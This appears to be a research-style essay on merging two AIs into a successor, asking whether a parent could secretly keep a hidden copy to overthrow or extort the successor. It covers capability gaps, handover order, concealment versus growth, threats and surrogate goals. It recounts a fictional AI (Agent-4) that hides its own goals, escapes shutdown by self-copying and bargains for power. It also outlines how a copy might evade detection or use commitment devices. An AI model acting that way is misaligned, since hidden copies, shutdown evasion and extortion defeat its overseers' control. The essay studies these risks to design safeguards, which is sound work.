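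*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models an attacker that can use AI both to strengthen its attacks and to degrade the AI defences already in place. The more defences there are, the more the attacker gains by degrading them, so a defender who starts with an advantage can lose some of it by investing more. This advantage is the difference in what one more unit of investment would achieve for each side, so a smaller advantage doesn't show that the defender is less secure overall. But a remnant that knows how S's defences work could be unusually good at degrading them, and B shouldn't assume that the benefit of a larger gap grows steadily.

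How S divides its defensive effort also matters. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models a system in which flaws and attackers come and go, and attackers attract more attackers. For a fixed defensive budget, the right balance between kinds of defence minimised successful exploits and let the system withstand a faster influx of attackers. In a related model, *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), the number of exposed weaknesses grew substantially when AI made attackers four times as fast but defenders did not speed up. Both papers use values chosen for illustration, so they support the general point more than any particular size of gap.

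*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports contests in which AI agents attacked and defended computer systems that had to stay in service. When the researchers counted a defence as successful only if it kept the system available, they found no statistically significant difference between the two sides' success rates. The agents had only 15 minutes, which was often too short to complete an attack with several stages, whereas a remnant could take years. The result is evidence that attackers don't always win, but the agents competed on similar terms, and B needs to know what happens when one side is hundreds of times stronger.

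*Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says it is unclear and contentious whether AI helps attackers or defenders more overall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also lists many open questions, and cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. A low value of m, or a p that hardly falls as S grows, is therefore a more realistic worry for engineered diseases than for most other attacks.

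B may not need to know whether attack or defense has the advantage in general. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) says people use "offense-defense balance" to mean several things, including the cost of an attack, the damage it does and the incentive to strike first. The paper calls deciding which side the balance favours "probably not so useful". B would do better to list the attacks that could deprive it of most of its proceeds and estimate P for each one.

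### What A could gain by hiding a copy

If S is strong enough to satisfy B, A also has little to gain from a remnant. Suppose the parents have equal weights and P is 0.004. If the remnant overthrew S, A's goals would get everything instead of half, so A can expect to gain at most 0.004 × 0.5 = 0.002 of the total, or 0.4 units out of 200. The actual gain would be lower because a fight would destroy some resources.

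Now suppose S has a 5% chance of finding the remnant, and takes away a tenth of A's share if it does. A's share is half the total, so the penalty is 0.05 of the total and A expects to lose 0.0025 of it, or 0.5 units. This is more than A would gain by hiding the remnant. But the result is close, and both the chance of detection and the penalty are invented. With the same penalty, A would gain on average from hiding the remnant if the chance of detection were below 4%. If A also wanted a copy as insurance against a faulty S, which was worth 0.2 units in the earlier example, its total gain would be 0.6 units, and the chance of detection would have to exceed 6% to make hiding a net loss.

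The same penalty, a tenth of the parent's share, is far too weak for a parent with a small share. If S spends only 5% of its resources on A's goals, overthrowing S would gain A the other 95%, so a remnant with P = 0.004 is worth 0.0038 of the total. The penalty is only 0.005 of the total, so S would have to catch 76% of remnants to make hiding one unattractive. If A stood to lose its whole share, catching about 8% would be enough.

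A remnant that could only destroy things is worth much less to A, because the damage would also set back A's goals. A would gain nothing by using it, but might gain something by threatening to use it.

A also chooses how much to hide, so P need not stay at 0.004. Suppose m is 1 and S is no more productive than the remnant. If A hides 10 units, the gap is only 19 and the remnant has a 5% chance of winning, which is worth about 5 units to A. If A would lose a tenth of its share when caught, S would have to catch half of such remnants to deter it. If S were 25 times as productive, the gap would be 475 and the same remnant would be worth only about 0.2 units to A.

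## Whether the gap holds during the handover and afterwards

The gaps calculated so far are between a remnant and a finished S that already owns what its parents had. At the start of the handover S owns nothing, so A could cheat before S is strong enough to protect B. The gap could also shrink after the parents shut down, if the remnant grows faster than S.

### S starts with nothing

Suppose A and B each hand over 10 of their 100 units at every step.

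| After step | S holds | Each parent holds | Both parents together | S's units per unit of one parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 200 | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | 90 | 180 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 60 | 70 | 140 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 80 | 60 | 120 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 2 |
| 6 | 120 | 40 | 80 | 3 |
| 8 | 160 | 20 | 40 | 8 |
| 9 | 180 | 10 | 20 | 18 |
| 10 | 200 | 0 | 0 | no parent left |

S overtakes a single parent after step 4, with 80 units against 60, and both together after step 6, with 120 against 80. After step 9 it has 18 times as much as either parent, still far less than the gap of 249 that B needed in the earlier example with m = 1, so S's dominance doesn't protect anyone until very late in the handover.

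S reaches a gap of 249 sooner if it uses resources better than its parents do. If it gets k times as much out of each unit, its gap over one parent after step n is 2kn/(10 − n). With k = 25, the gap is 200 after step 8 and 450 after step 9, so even a far more capable S needs nine of the ten steps.

A small remnant also faces a weaker opponent at first. If A has hidden 0.2 units, S has 100 times as much after the first step and reaches 999 times as much only at the end. But B still has 90 units after the first step and knows where most of A's resources are, so an early attack by the remnant would give B a reason to strike back at A.

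S's early weakness gives the parents a reasonable chance of stopping it if it turns out to be faulty, because up to step 5 they are together at least as strong as S. They might pause at step 4 or 5 to see how S behaves with real resources. If S is much more capable than they are, though, they have to test it with far fewer resources. With k = 25, S matches both parents combined once it has about 7.7 units, less than 4 from each. A more capable S can protect B sooner, but the parents have less time to correct it before it becomes too strong for them.

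### If a parent stops transferring

A could wait until B has transferred some of its resources and then keep the rest of its own. Dai's remedy was to decide in advance what S would do. If one parent fails to complete its transfer, S acts exactly as the other would have. S pursues the agreed mix of goals only if both complete the transfer. A parent that completes its transfer still benefits from the resources it handed over, because S uses them on its behalf.

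In a gradual handover, this rule also makes quitting more expensive at every step. Suppose A quits after n steps. S then sides with B and brings along the 10n units that A had already transferred, so B's side has 100 + 10n units and A has 100 − 10n. If they go to war, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the units, and the winner takes the 160 units that survive, A can expect

160 × (100 − 10n)/200 = 80 − 8n.

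That is 72 units after one step and 40 after five, compared with 100 if A completes the merger.

However, B can expect 80 + 8n from the same war, which is more than 100 from step 3 onwards. B then gains if it can make S believe that A has quit, perhaps by blocking A's deliveries or tampering with the sensors that record them. The parents could use a milder rule for unclear cases, under which S returns what each parent contributed. Each would then have 100 units again and could expect 80 from a war or 95 from a truce. Neither would gain by staging a failure. But the refund would take time, and one parent might attack while S still had some of the other's equipment.

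A simple game describes such agreements more generally. Each parent submits a joint plan and a fallback strategy. If the two plans match, a shared machine carries out the plan, and if they differ, each parent's fallback takes effect. The parents can sustain any plan that gives each of them at least its security level, which is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other does. Neither parent has a reason to deviate from such a plan, because the other's fallback can hold it to its security level, but a parent would reject a plan that gave it less.

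If war is the worst that A and B can do to each other, each has a security level of 80 units. They could then sustain any split of the 200 units that gives each at least 80, so the game shows which agreements would hold but not which one they should choose. Adding a step in which each parent decides whether to transfer its resources doesn't change the result, as long as S can carry out the fallback against a parent that refuses.

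All of this assumes that S can detect a refusal. S can confirm that A delivered the 100 units it declared, but not that A had only 100 to begin with. The rule therefore protects B against a parent that openly stops the handover, but not against one that secretly keeps a remnant. The rule may also create another copy, because S might need to contain a working copy of A to act exactly as A would. S would then have to delete that copy once the handover was complete.

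The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how powerful AIs might fail to cooperate, also warns that conditional commitments can make conflict worse. They let an AI cooperate only if the other has made the same commitment, but they also let each side lock in incompatible demands. If A and B each built its own successor that refused to accept less than 60% of the resources, neither successor could back down. The parents should therefore finish bargaining before either builds anything that can't change its instructions.

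### Who moves first and who shuts down last

Even with a good rule for failed transfers, the parents have to act in some order. Ideally both transfers would happen together or not at all, but A can't know that B has given up control until a signal arrives, and if A waits for that signal, B has gone first. If they are 20 light-minutes apart, A has to wait at least 40 minutes to learn how B responded to a message.

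Dai's rule removes most of the danger of transferring first. If A transfers everything and B never follows, S works for A with A's own resources, so A is roughly as well off as before. A is slightly less safe, because B helped build the machine that now controls those resources and knows where it is. B might disable S before S concludes that B won't transfer anything.

Transferring gradually and in plain view also limits the loss. If the parents take turns handing over 10 units at a time, neither is ever more than 10 units ahead, and with steps of one unit, neither can lose more than one unit to a sudden refusal. Smaller steps don't solve the underlying problem, because if the parents can make each small transfer free of risk, they can do the same for a single large one, and if they can't, someone still risks losing something at each step. But parents who aren't certain that their safeguards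 work would still rather discover a fault after one unit than after a hundred.

Some resources can't be handed over gradually. A treaty with an outside power, for example, belongs either to A or to S. The parents might hand over such resources in pairs of similar value, one from each parent, but whichever parent went first would have to rely entirely on the conditional rule.

Order also matters when A and B shut down. If they agree to shut down at the same moment, each has a reason to wait and see whether the other does it. Suppose they try this after step 6, when S has 120 units and each parent has 40. If B shuts down and A doesn't, A might seize B's unguarded 40 units and face S with 80 instead of 40.

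The parents can mostly avoid this by shutting down only after they have transferred everything except the equipment they run on. If that equipment is one unit each, a parent that refuses to shut down faces an S that has 198 units, knows where the parent's equipment is, and could cut off its power. An open refusal is then a minor problem for S, but a secret refusal brings back the problem of remnants.

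### Growth after the handover

The gap now depends on how fast each side grows. Let T_S and T_R be the number of years that S and the remnant take to double their effective strength. After t years the gap is

G(t) = G(0) × 2^(t/T_S − t/T_R).

Suppose S starts out 1,000 times as strong as the remnant. If the remnant's strength doubles every 6 months and S's doubles every 12, the gap halves each year and the two are equally strong after about 10 years. If the rates are reversed, the gap doubles each year and exceeds a million after 10 years. If they grow equally fast, the gap stays at 1,000.

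A small difference in growth rates also matters if S is meant to last. If the remnant grows by 4% a year and S by 3%, the remnant catches up in about 715 years. Finnveden and colleagues thought a dominant institution could survive for millions of years.

The remnant might grow faster than S. With 0.2 units, it needs only another 0.2 to double, while S would need another 200 and might be running out of places to find them. S also has to use some of its units for the agreed goals, which the remnant doesn't have to do.

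But a remnant that wants to stay hidden can't grow by openly buying chips or connecting a data centre to the grid. It has to spread its equipment over many sites and run it slowly enough that nobody notices the heat. On Earth almost everything belongs to S, so the remnant must either steal from S or use what S has overlooked, and each theft gives S another chance to find it.

Suppose, for example, that S has a 1% chance per year of finding a remnant with one unit, and that this chance rises in proportion to the remnant's size. A remnant that stays at one unit has a 93% chance of lasting seven years. If it doubles every year instead, the annual chance of discovery rises from 1% in the first year to 64% in the seventh, and the remnant has only an 18% chance of lasting that long. If S also doubled every year, a remnant that survived would be the same size relative to S as it was at the start.

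The ten-year path to parity is therefore misleading. By then S would have about 200,000 units, and the remnant could hardly hide as many on a planet that S controls. But the remnant may not need parity. After two years at the same rates, it would have 3.2 units to S's 800, and the gap would already be down to 250 to 1. A remnant that small might well still be hidden, so B should worry more about the first few years than about the tenth.

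#### When hiding doesn't slow the remnant down

A copy that isn't trying to grow doesn't face the trade-off between growing and hiding. It can sit on a drive for decades without doing anything S could notice. But it falls further behind S the longer it waits, and its keys and its knowledge of S's weaknesses go out of date. It also can't watch for a good moment to act while it is switched off. It needs a timer or a small program to wake it, and a program that monitors the outside world is easier to find than a drive.

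Distance is a bigger problem for S. Suppose A launches a probe that carries a copy of itself and travels at half the speed of light, and S discovers the launch ten years later. If S immediately sends a pursuer at 60% of the speed of light, it catches the probe 60 years after the probe's launch, 30 light years away. If the pursuer is no faster than the probe, it catches up only when the probe stops, and by then the copy may have started building. Forethought's plan to put a nightwatchman on every probe would help only with probes that S launched or knew about.

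An outside ally could also free a remnant from the limits that hiding imposes. Suppose a neighbour that took no part in the merger has 20 units, and a remnant with one unit offers to tell it where S's defences are weak. S, with 199 units, now faces 21, a gap of about 9.5. The neighbour can keep growing openly, because S expects it to exist. B can at least foresee this danger, and should include potential allies when it calculates the gap.

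Finally, the gap can narrow even if the remnant gains no resources. If A hides one unit and S is 25 times as productive, the gap starts at 199 × 25 = 4,975. If the remnant keeps doing research and both sides eventually reach the limits of technology, S loses its productivity advantage and the gap falls to 199. S may reach those limits long before the remnant does, but it can't go beyond them.

### How quickly a frozen AI falls behind

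Nobody has observed a remnant, but released AI models offer a partial comparison, because a copy of a model doesn't improve when its developer builds a better one. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150, and its GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, scores 159. An unchanged copy of GPT-5 would therefore have fallen nine points behind in a little over eight months. The estimates are imprecise, and their uncertainty ranges overlap slightly.

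Epoch AI also compared closed models with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. From January to May 2026, the best open models were an average of four months, or eight points, behind. Developers of open models keep releasing new ones, so this lag resembles that of a rival that keeps improving but never catches up. It doesn't measure how a frozen copy would fare.

The lag may be longer in computer security. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a more recent estimate of six to seven months, dated October 2026. The two estimates are based on different tests and models, so they don't show that the lag has started to grow again.

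Points on an index can't be converted into the gap G, which is a ratio of strengths. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a somewhat more interpretable measure, which is how long a task takes human experts when a model can complete it 80% of the time. By February 2026 AISI estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a model frozen for a year could handle tasks only about a sixth as long as the newest model.

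Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than the trend. AISI cautions that the trend isn't a forecast, and AISI's longest task takes an expert only 12 hours. An AI also doesn't become six times as strong in a conflict by being able to complete tasks six times as long.

AISI's simulated attacks are closer to what a remnant might attempt. In *The Last Ones*, a model that already has access to a company's network has to complete 32 steps to take full control of it, which AISI thinks would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 steps. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI reported that a newer version had finished it in 6 of 10.

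The next generation improved again in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on several sets of security challenges. Astra's average success rate on one set was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol, but neither model solved any of the hardest challenges in another set. How far an older model has fallen behind therefore depends on the task, and a model with a lower average may not have fallen behind on every task.

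#### A copy that falls behind can still do harm

A frozen copy becomes weaker relative to newer AIs but keeps its absolute ability to do harm. Opus 4.6, for example, didn't get worse at attacking networks when Mythos Preview appeared.

Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, shows that a model can be behind and still be capable enough. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government evaluators found that it performed significantly below the newest models on cyber tasks. Yet it completed the attack *The Last Ones* in one of 10 attempts, according to TechInformed. No model had completed that attack before Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced only in April. Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights for anyone to use. AISI notes that after such a release, copies can run on private systems where nobody can monitor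 them, and developers can never withdraw the model.

A weaker AI can also learn from a stronger defender's repairs. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 per attack. The fixes were public but hadn't yet reached users. S could avoid this by installing its repairs everywhere before revealing them. If it overlooked some of its machines, a remnant might learn from each repair how to attack those machines.

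These results are weak evidence about whether a frozen copy could harm S itself, because AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. S can also make an old copy's knowledge of how to attack software useless by replacing that software. It can't do the same with chemistry, since instructions for making sarin will work as well in fifty years as they do now if the copy can get the ingredients.

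Capable AIs may also come to need less hardware. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics processors matched the best models from a year or less before. A frozen copy doesn't benefit from this unless it learns the newer methods. S therefore has some reason to keep secret its research on smaller and more efficient AIs, even from people it wants to help.

### Adding up the risk over centuries

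An annual risk that looks negligible can become large if it lasts. If a remnant has a 0.01% chance of succeeding each year, its chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 years is

1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 9.5%.

The total risk over 10,000 years is 63%. To keep the total over 1,000 years below one in 250, the limit used earlier, B would need a constant annual risk below about one in 250,000.

If the risk instead starts at 0.01% and halves every year, the total is only about 0.02%, however long S lasts, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on never exceeds 2. Half of that total comes in the first year and a quarter in the second.

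How fast the risk falls depends on the contest as well as on growth. Suppose the gap doubles every year and the annual risk follows the ratio formula. With m = 1, the risk roughly halves each year, which gives the total of 0.02%. With m = 0.5, it falls by only about 29% a year, and the total is 0.034%. If the gap stays the same, the risk does too, and the total keeps rising. A slower decline may still be good enough, since a risk that starts at 0.01% and falls by 1% a year adds up to about 1%.

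This would no longer hold if part of the risk stayed constant, as with the attack mentioned earlier that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of working however strong S becomes. One attempt a year would add about 1% over 1,000 years, roughly 50 times the total from the risk that halves. B should therefore care much more about whether S can eventually block every serious attack than about whether the initial risk is 0.01% or 0.02%. An old copy with access to a few dangerous materials might pose this kind of constant risk.

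The 9.5% figure is too high for two reasons. First, it assumes that a remnant exists. If B's search has lowered that probability to 9%, as in the earlier example where it caught nine copies in ten, the chance that a remnant both exists and succeeds within 1,000 years is about 0.9%. This chance can't exceed 9% over any number of years, because in the other 91% of cases there is no remnant.

Second, an attack in year 900 can't undo what S has already done for B's goals. If S produces the same benefit every year for 1,000 years and a successful attack ends it, B loses an average of 4.8% of the total when a remnant exists, about half the 9.5% figure. This doesn't help if B mainly wants something to survive permanently, or if S saves most of its resources for later. In those cases, nearly everything B hopes to gain is still at stake in the final centuries, and S has to keep its lead until the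 end.

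## What a remnant could gain by threats

A remnant too weak to overthrow S could still threaten to do damage unless S made concessions. If S gave in, the remnant would gain without having to carry out the threat. A could therefore have a reason to hide a copy even if the copy had no chance of overthrowing S.

### Taking and hurting

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling distinguished taking what you want from making someone give it to you. Taking it requires more strength than the other side has, but making someone hand it over requires only the power to hurt them, a power that their own strength does much less to reduce. Schelling wrote, "Opposing strengths may cancel each other, pain and grief do not." Two armies can't both overpower each other, but each may be able to hurt the other's people.

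A side that can't win can still bargain if it can hurt its opponent. Schelling's examples include the Jews in Palestine in the late 1940s, who couldn't expel the British but could cause enough pain and fear to influence their decisions. In Algeria, French troops kept trying to turn the war into a contest of strength. They failed partly because the nationalists lived close to the people they attacked, and the army couldn't protect the victims.

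Superior strength used to give better protection. Schelling observed that in most earlier wars, an army had to beat the enemy's army before it could reach the enemy's people, so the losers could rarely do the same harm to the winners. Nuclear weapons let a country devastate another without defeating its forces first. The capability gap, G, is most useful for predicting the older kind of war, and it poorly predicts what S would concede to a remnant that can already reach something B cares about.

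For a threat to work, S has to know what the remnant wants, believe that the harm depends on S's own answer, and expect that complying will prevent the harm. The two sides' interests also can't be completely opposed. If A wanted B's forest gone for its own sake, a remnant of A would burn it unless S offered more than the fire was worth to A.

### A demand for 2% of everything

Suppose the remnant has a 20% chance of destroying 10% of all value by one of the physical means described earlier. If S has 200 units, its expected loss is 0.2 × 20 = 4 units, or 2%. If S simply minimised its expected loss, it would hand over up to 4 units to end the threat.

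After paying, S has 196 units and spends 98 on each parent's goals. If the remnant uses its 4 units as well as S would, A's goals get 102 units and B's get 98. A has gained 2 units, five times the most it could gain from the earlier remnant with a 1-in-250 chance of overthrowing S. The payment also makes the remnant stronger. If it held one unit when it made the demand, S's advantage in units falls from 199:1 to 39:1.

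The remnant might do better to leave the units with S. If S is five times as productive, 4 units spent by the remnant do only as much for A's goals as 0.8 units spent by S. A ends up with 98.8, less than it had without the threat. The remnant could instead demand that S spend 102 units on A's goals and 98 on B's. This is also safer, because the remnant doesn't have to collect anything.

That demand reveals a flaw in the original design of S, which uses the even split only to break ties. Every split has the same weighted average, so S would lose nothing by its own measure if it gave A everything. It would therefore do so to avoid even a tiny risk of damage. The 2% limit holds only if S counts any departure from the even split as a loss, so the parents should make the even split a fixed rule.

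A remnant that has won one concession can demand another. If S gave up 2% of what it had left each time, it would lose half of what it started with after 35 concessions. An S that foresees this has much less reason to give in the first time. The remnant could offer to surrender its weapon, but it would have to show that it had no second one. That would be just as hard as proving to B that A had kept no copies, which A couldn't do.

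### Whether the remnant would carry out the threat

S already spends half its resources on A's goals, so if the remnant destroys 20 shared units, A's goals lose 10 and B's lose 10. Once S has refused the demand, an attack gains the remnant nothing. The attack has a 20% chance of success, so A's goals lose 2 units on average. S might therefore ignore the demand.

However, a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt both sides, as long as the other side believes it. In *The Art of Commitment*, the book's second chapter, Schelling gives the example of pedestrians who stop lorries by walking in front of them. He also describes a chemist in Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent* who supplies anarchists with explosives and walks past the London police unharmed. The chemist carries a bomb in his jacket with one hand on the detonator, and the police believe he would blow himself up along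 with them.

Announcing a threat may not be enough, because the other side may expect you to change your mind when the time comes. Schelling's solution was to give up the choice, as an army does when it burns the bridge behind it. The enemy then has what lawyers call the "last clear chance" to avoid a collision. A could give up the choice by leaving behind a simple device, instead of a copy of itself, set to go off unless S changes the split by a certain date. Because the device has no goals, it would go off even if that harmed A's goals.

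Leaving such a device gains A 2 units if S gives in and loses it 2 on average if S doesn't, so A should do it only if it thinks S is more likely than not to give in. S also has to believe that the device exists and will go off. A could leave S a copy of the design, but S can't confirm that the hidden device follows it. A could also arrange for a smaller device to go off as a demonstration, though this would use up a weapon and give S something to trace.

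The threat is much more believable if the remnant can aim at something only B values. Suppose a forest is worth 20 units to B and nothing to A. Burning it doesn't set back A's goals, so A's share in S no longer restrains the remnant. The parents could restore some of that restraint by having S compensate B at the expense of A's goals. If A's and B's goals both start at 100 and the fire reduces B's to 80, S moves 10 units from A's goals to B's, leaving both at 90. But compensation doesn't help if B wanted that particular forest.

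### An S that never pays

The parents could build S to refuse every demand. Schelling remarked that a threat of pure damage won't work against a vehicle with nobody in it. Likewise, a remnant that knows S will never give in gains nothing by threatening it.

Refusal doesn't have to deter every threat to be worthwhile. If the remnant would have settled for 2 units, and S loses 4 units on average each time the remnant carries out a threat, refusing is better as long as it deters more than half of all threats. If the remnant would have insisted on the full 4 units, refusing is better if it deters any threats. Refusing also gives A less reason to hide a copy.

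The danger is a remnant that doesn't believe S will refuse. A copy made late in the negotiations would probably believe it, because A helped build S and saw the rule added. But a copy that A made before it met B knows nothing about S. Even if S published its code, that copy couldn't confirm that S runs it, and a device on a timer can't respond to new information. A might also have set up its device before the parents agreed on S's policy, hoping to commit itself first. If neither side can back down, the attack goes ahead even though both lose.

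Baumann's post *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, on the Center on Long-Term Risk's blog, adds that a policy of refusing to give in to threats may itself provoke punishment. Extortionists lose by such policies, so they have a reason to hurt anyone who considers adopting one. This is less of a worry in a merger, because a remnant that wanted to discourage the parents would have to threaten them while they were still designing S, and B would then learn about it before giving anything up.

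S also has to distinguish threats from honest offers, which Baumann considers quite difficult. For example, a remnant might offer to reveal its location in return for one unit. Accepting would end the danger at little loss to S, but if A expected S to accept, A could hide a copy just to make this offer.

### Cutting A's share

S could also reduce A's share whenever a remnant of A appears. The penalty described earlier, which cuts the share from 50% to 40%, would take 20 units from A. A remnant that stays hidden only risks this penalty, but one that makes a demand on A's behalf reveals itself, so A would lose 20 units to gain 2. The remnant would presumably also demand that S waive the penalty, so the penalty deters threats only if S refuses to bargain over it.

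A harsher penalty for keeping a remnant can make the remnant more likely to carry out its threat, because A's goals have less left to lose. If the remnant destroys 20 units, A's goals lose 10 with a 50% share, 8 with a 40% share, and nothing if A has forfeited its whole share. S should therefore take only part of A's share when it finds a remnant, and hold the rest in reserve as a penalty for an actual attack.

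The penalty also gives B a reason to frame A by planting a copy of it, because the 20 units go to B's goals. B might not need a copy, since a program that sends S a demand in A's name could be enough. Either fake would be easy to make, and A would no longer exist to defend itself.

If S took 20 units from B whenever it uncovered a false flag, B would gain by planting one only if it expected to fool S more than half the time. A penalty of 60 units would raise that threshold to three-quarters. But a heavier penalty for framing also increases the reward for making the other parent look guilty of it. A could plant a clumsy forgery of itself that seems to come from B, and collect the 60 units.

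S could remove the reward by destroying the forfeited units or spending them on something neither parent values. Spending them on defence isn't quite enough, because if S would have spent 20 units on defence anyway, half of them from B's share, B's goals still gain 10. Destroying units is wasteful, but S would have to do it only after finding what looks like a remnant. S could still take 20 units from A by mistake.

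### Giving S something harmless to protect

Baumann proposes a way to make threats less harmful without refusing them. An agent adopts a "surrogate goal", something it didn't originally care about, hoping that extortionists will threaten that instead. In his example, Alice fears death threats, so she makes herself care strongly about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extortionist can now threaten to make the sphere. Alice may still pay, but if she refuses and the extortionist follows through, she has lost nothing that she originally valued.

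In the merger, S would react to a threat to make the sphere as it would to a threat to destroy a city. If S refused half of all demands and the remnant always carried out its threat when refused, the real damage would fall from an average of 2 units per demand to zero. S would still lose resources whenever it gave in to a demand.

The remnant has to believe that S cares about the sphere. Baumann notes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that an agent's behaviour is one of the main sources of evidence about its goals. S won't seem to care about spheres unless it uses resources to prevent them, and those resources are wasted. A merger partly avoids this problem, because A watched the parents build the goal into S and a recent copy of A would remember that.

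A surrogate goal also removes a restraint on the remnant. Destroying 20 shared units sets A's goals back by 10, while making a platinum sphere barely affects them. The remnant's threat to make the sphere is therefore much more believable than its threat to destroy the city, and S may give in more often. To avoid this, S would have to be as sceptical of the sphere threat as it would have been of the city threat.

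The remnant may also find it easier to attack the city. Baumann points out that threateners can have private information about how hard each threat would be to carry out. If A hid a finished weapon, the remnant can use it with little further effort, but it would still have to find the platinum for the sphere. S could care somewhat more about the sphere to tempt the remnant to threaten that instead. But if S cared 10% more, the most it would pay would also rise by 10%, from 4 units to 4.4.

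Baumann also discusses the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that an agent with a surrogate goal wouldn't want to keep it. Once S cares about the sphere, it has a reason to protect the sphere with another surrogate goal, or to delete the goal so that nobody can threaten it. Baumann replies that the agent could commit to keeping its new goals, perhaps by valuing them for their own sake. The parents need S to keep its goals in any case, so this commitment adds less difficulty to a merger than it would elsewhere.

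#### Tests on language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give surrogate goals to AI agents based on language models. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly surrogate threat. In one scenario, a rival's ordinary threat is to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the agent's owner, and its surrogate threat is to burn $100. The agent should be equally likely to give in to either.

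Instructing the model to adopt the goal worked poorly. Training it on examples or splitting the task into three separate prompts worked much better. The first prompt is used to detect a surrogate threat, the second to translate it into the ordinary threat, and the third, which doesn't mention surrogate goals, to get a response. Oesterheld and colleagues separated the steps partly because a model with information that a threat is harmless might be less likely to give in. In 1,216 other situations in which money might burn without any threat, the three prompts changed the model's decisions by at most about 1–5%, compared with about 9% for the trained models.

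These are modest tests with old models, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus, and they let the models only give in or refuse. They tested the target's reaction but not whether a threatener would switch to the surrogate, which is what B most needs to know. S would have the same difficulty as the models, because it knows the sphere is harmless. If the remnant expects S to act on that knowledge, it will threaten the city instead.

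Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, an arrangement that leaves every side at least as well off as in the original conflict, however that conflict would have gone. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate the idea with a version of Chicken, in which two players each choose to dare or swerve. If both dare, each gets −9. Without having to agree on who would have won, they can agree beforehand to play a substitute game with the same strategic structure, in which that outcome gives each of them −2 on average and no other outcome is worse than before.

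This requires joint commitments that both sides believe, but S can't check what a hidden remnant has committed to. The parents could agree on rules for remnants in advance, but a parent that secretly keeps a copy may also have built it to ignore those rules. Adopting a surrogate goal is more practical here because S can do it without the remnant's agreement.

### Agent-4's bargain

The early-2026 follow-up to *AI 2027*, in which rival AIs design Consensus-1, describes an AI that bargains from a weak position. Agent-4, which belongs to the American company OpenBrain, secretly has its own goals. It expects that it may be shut down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy, which allies with China's leading AI, later called Deep-2. When the US government orders Agent-4's shutdown, Agent-4 survives because the copy in China sends more copies to crypto-mining farms and cloud providers around the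 world.

Agent-4 then publishes its own weights, and more than a dozen countries start using it. Many governments put it in charge of aiming their drones and missiles, and it helps terrorist groups begin making viruses. Even so, Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over the world. They negotiate with Elara-3, the leading American AI, and secure rights to 25% of space for Agent-4 and 50% for Deep-2.

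If Agent-4 and Deep-2's shares had matched their chance of winning a war, they would have received 10% between them. They get more because a war would kill people whom Elara-3 wants to protect, and because Elara-3 would rather accept a smaller share than risk losing everything. Agent-4 and Deep-2 have less to lose from a war because they care little about Earth and expect to fall behind if they wait.

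A remnant of A would be in a much weaker position than Agent-4, because it would have to hide, whereas whole governments run Agent-4 openly. Elara-3 also doesn't pursue Agent-4's goals, so Agent-4 has no existing share to protect. Most importantly, Elara-3 isn't dominant, because the United States has only narrowly regained the lead when the negotiations begin. The story therefore shows what threats might achieve without a large capability gap.

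The story is also an invented illustration, so it isn't evidence that such threats work. Its author thought the deal could plausibly collapse into a world war, but chose the ending in which it holds, largely because that was easier to model. The story also doesn't explain in any detail how Agent-4 proves it has its weapons without helping Elara-3 find them.

Agent-4 is more like a parent that quits during the handover. After step 6 of the earlier example, S has 120 units and A has 40, so A faces an opponent only three times as strong and still has weapons. Under Dai's rule, S would stop working for A's goals and side with B, so A would also have less reason to spare what S controls. The parents could reduce this danger by giving up their most destructive weapons in the first few steps.
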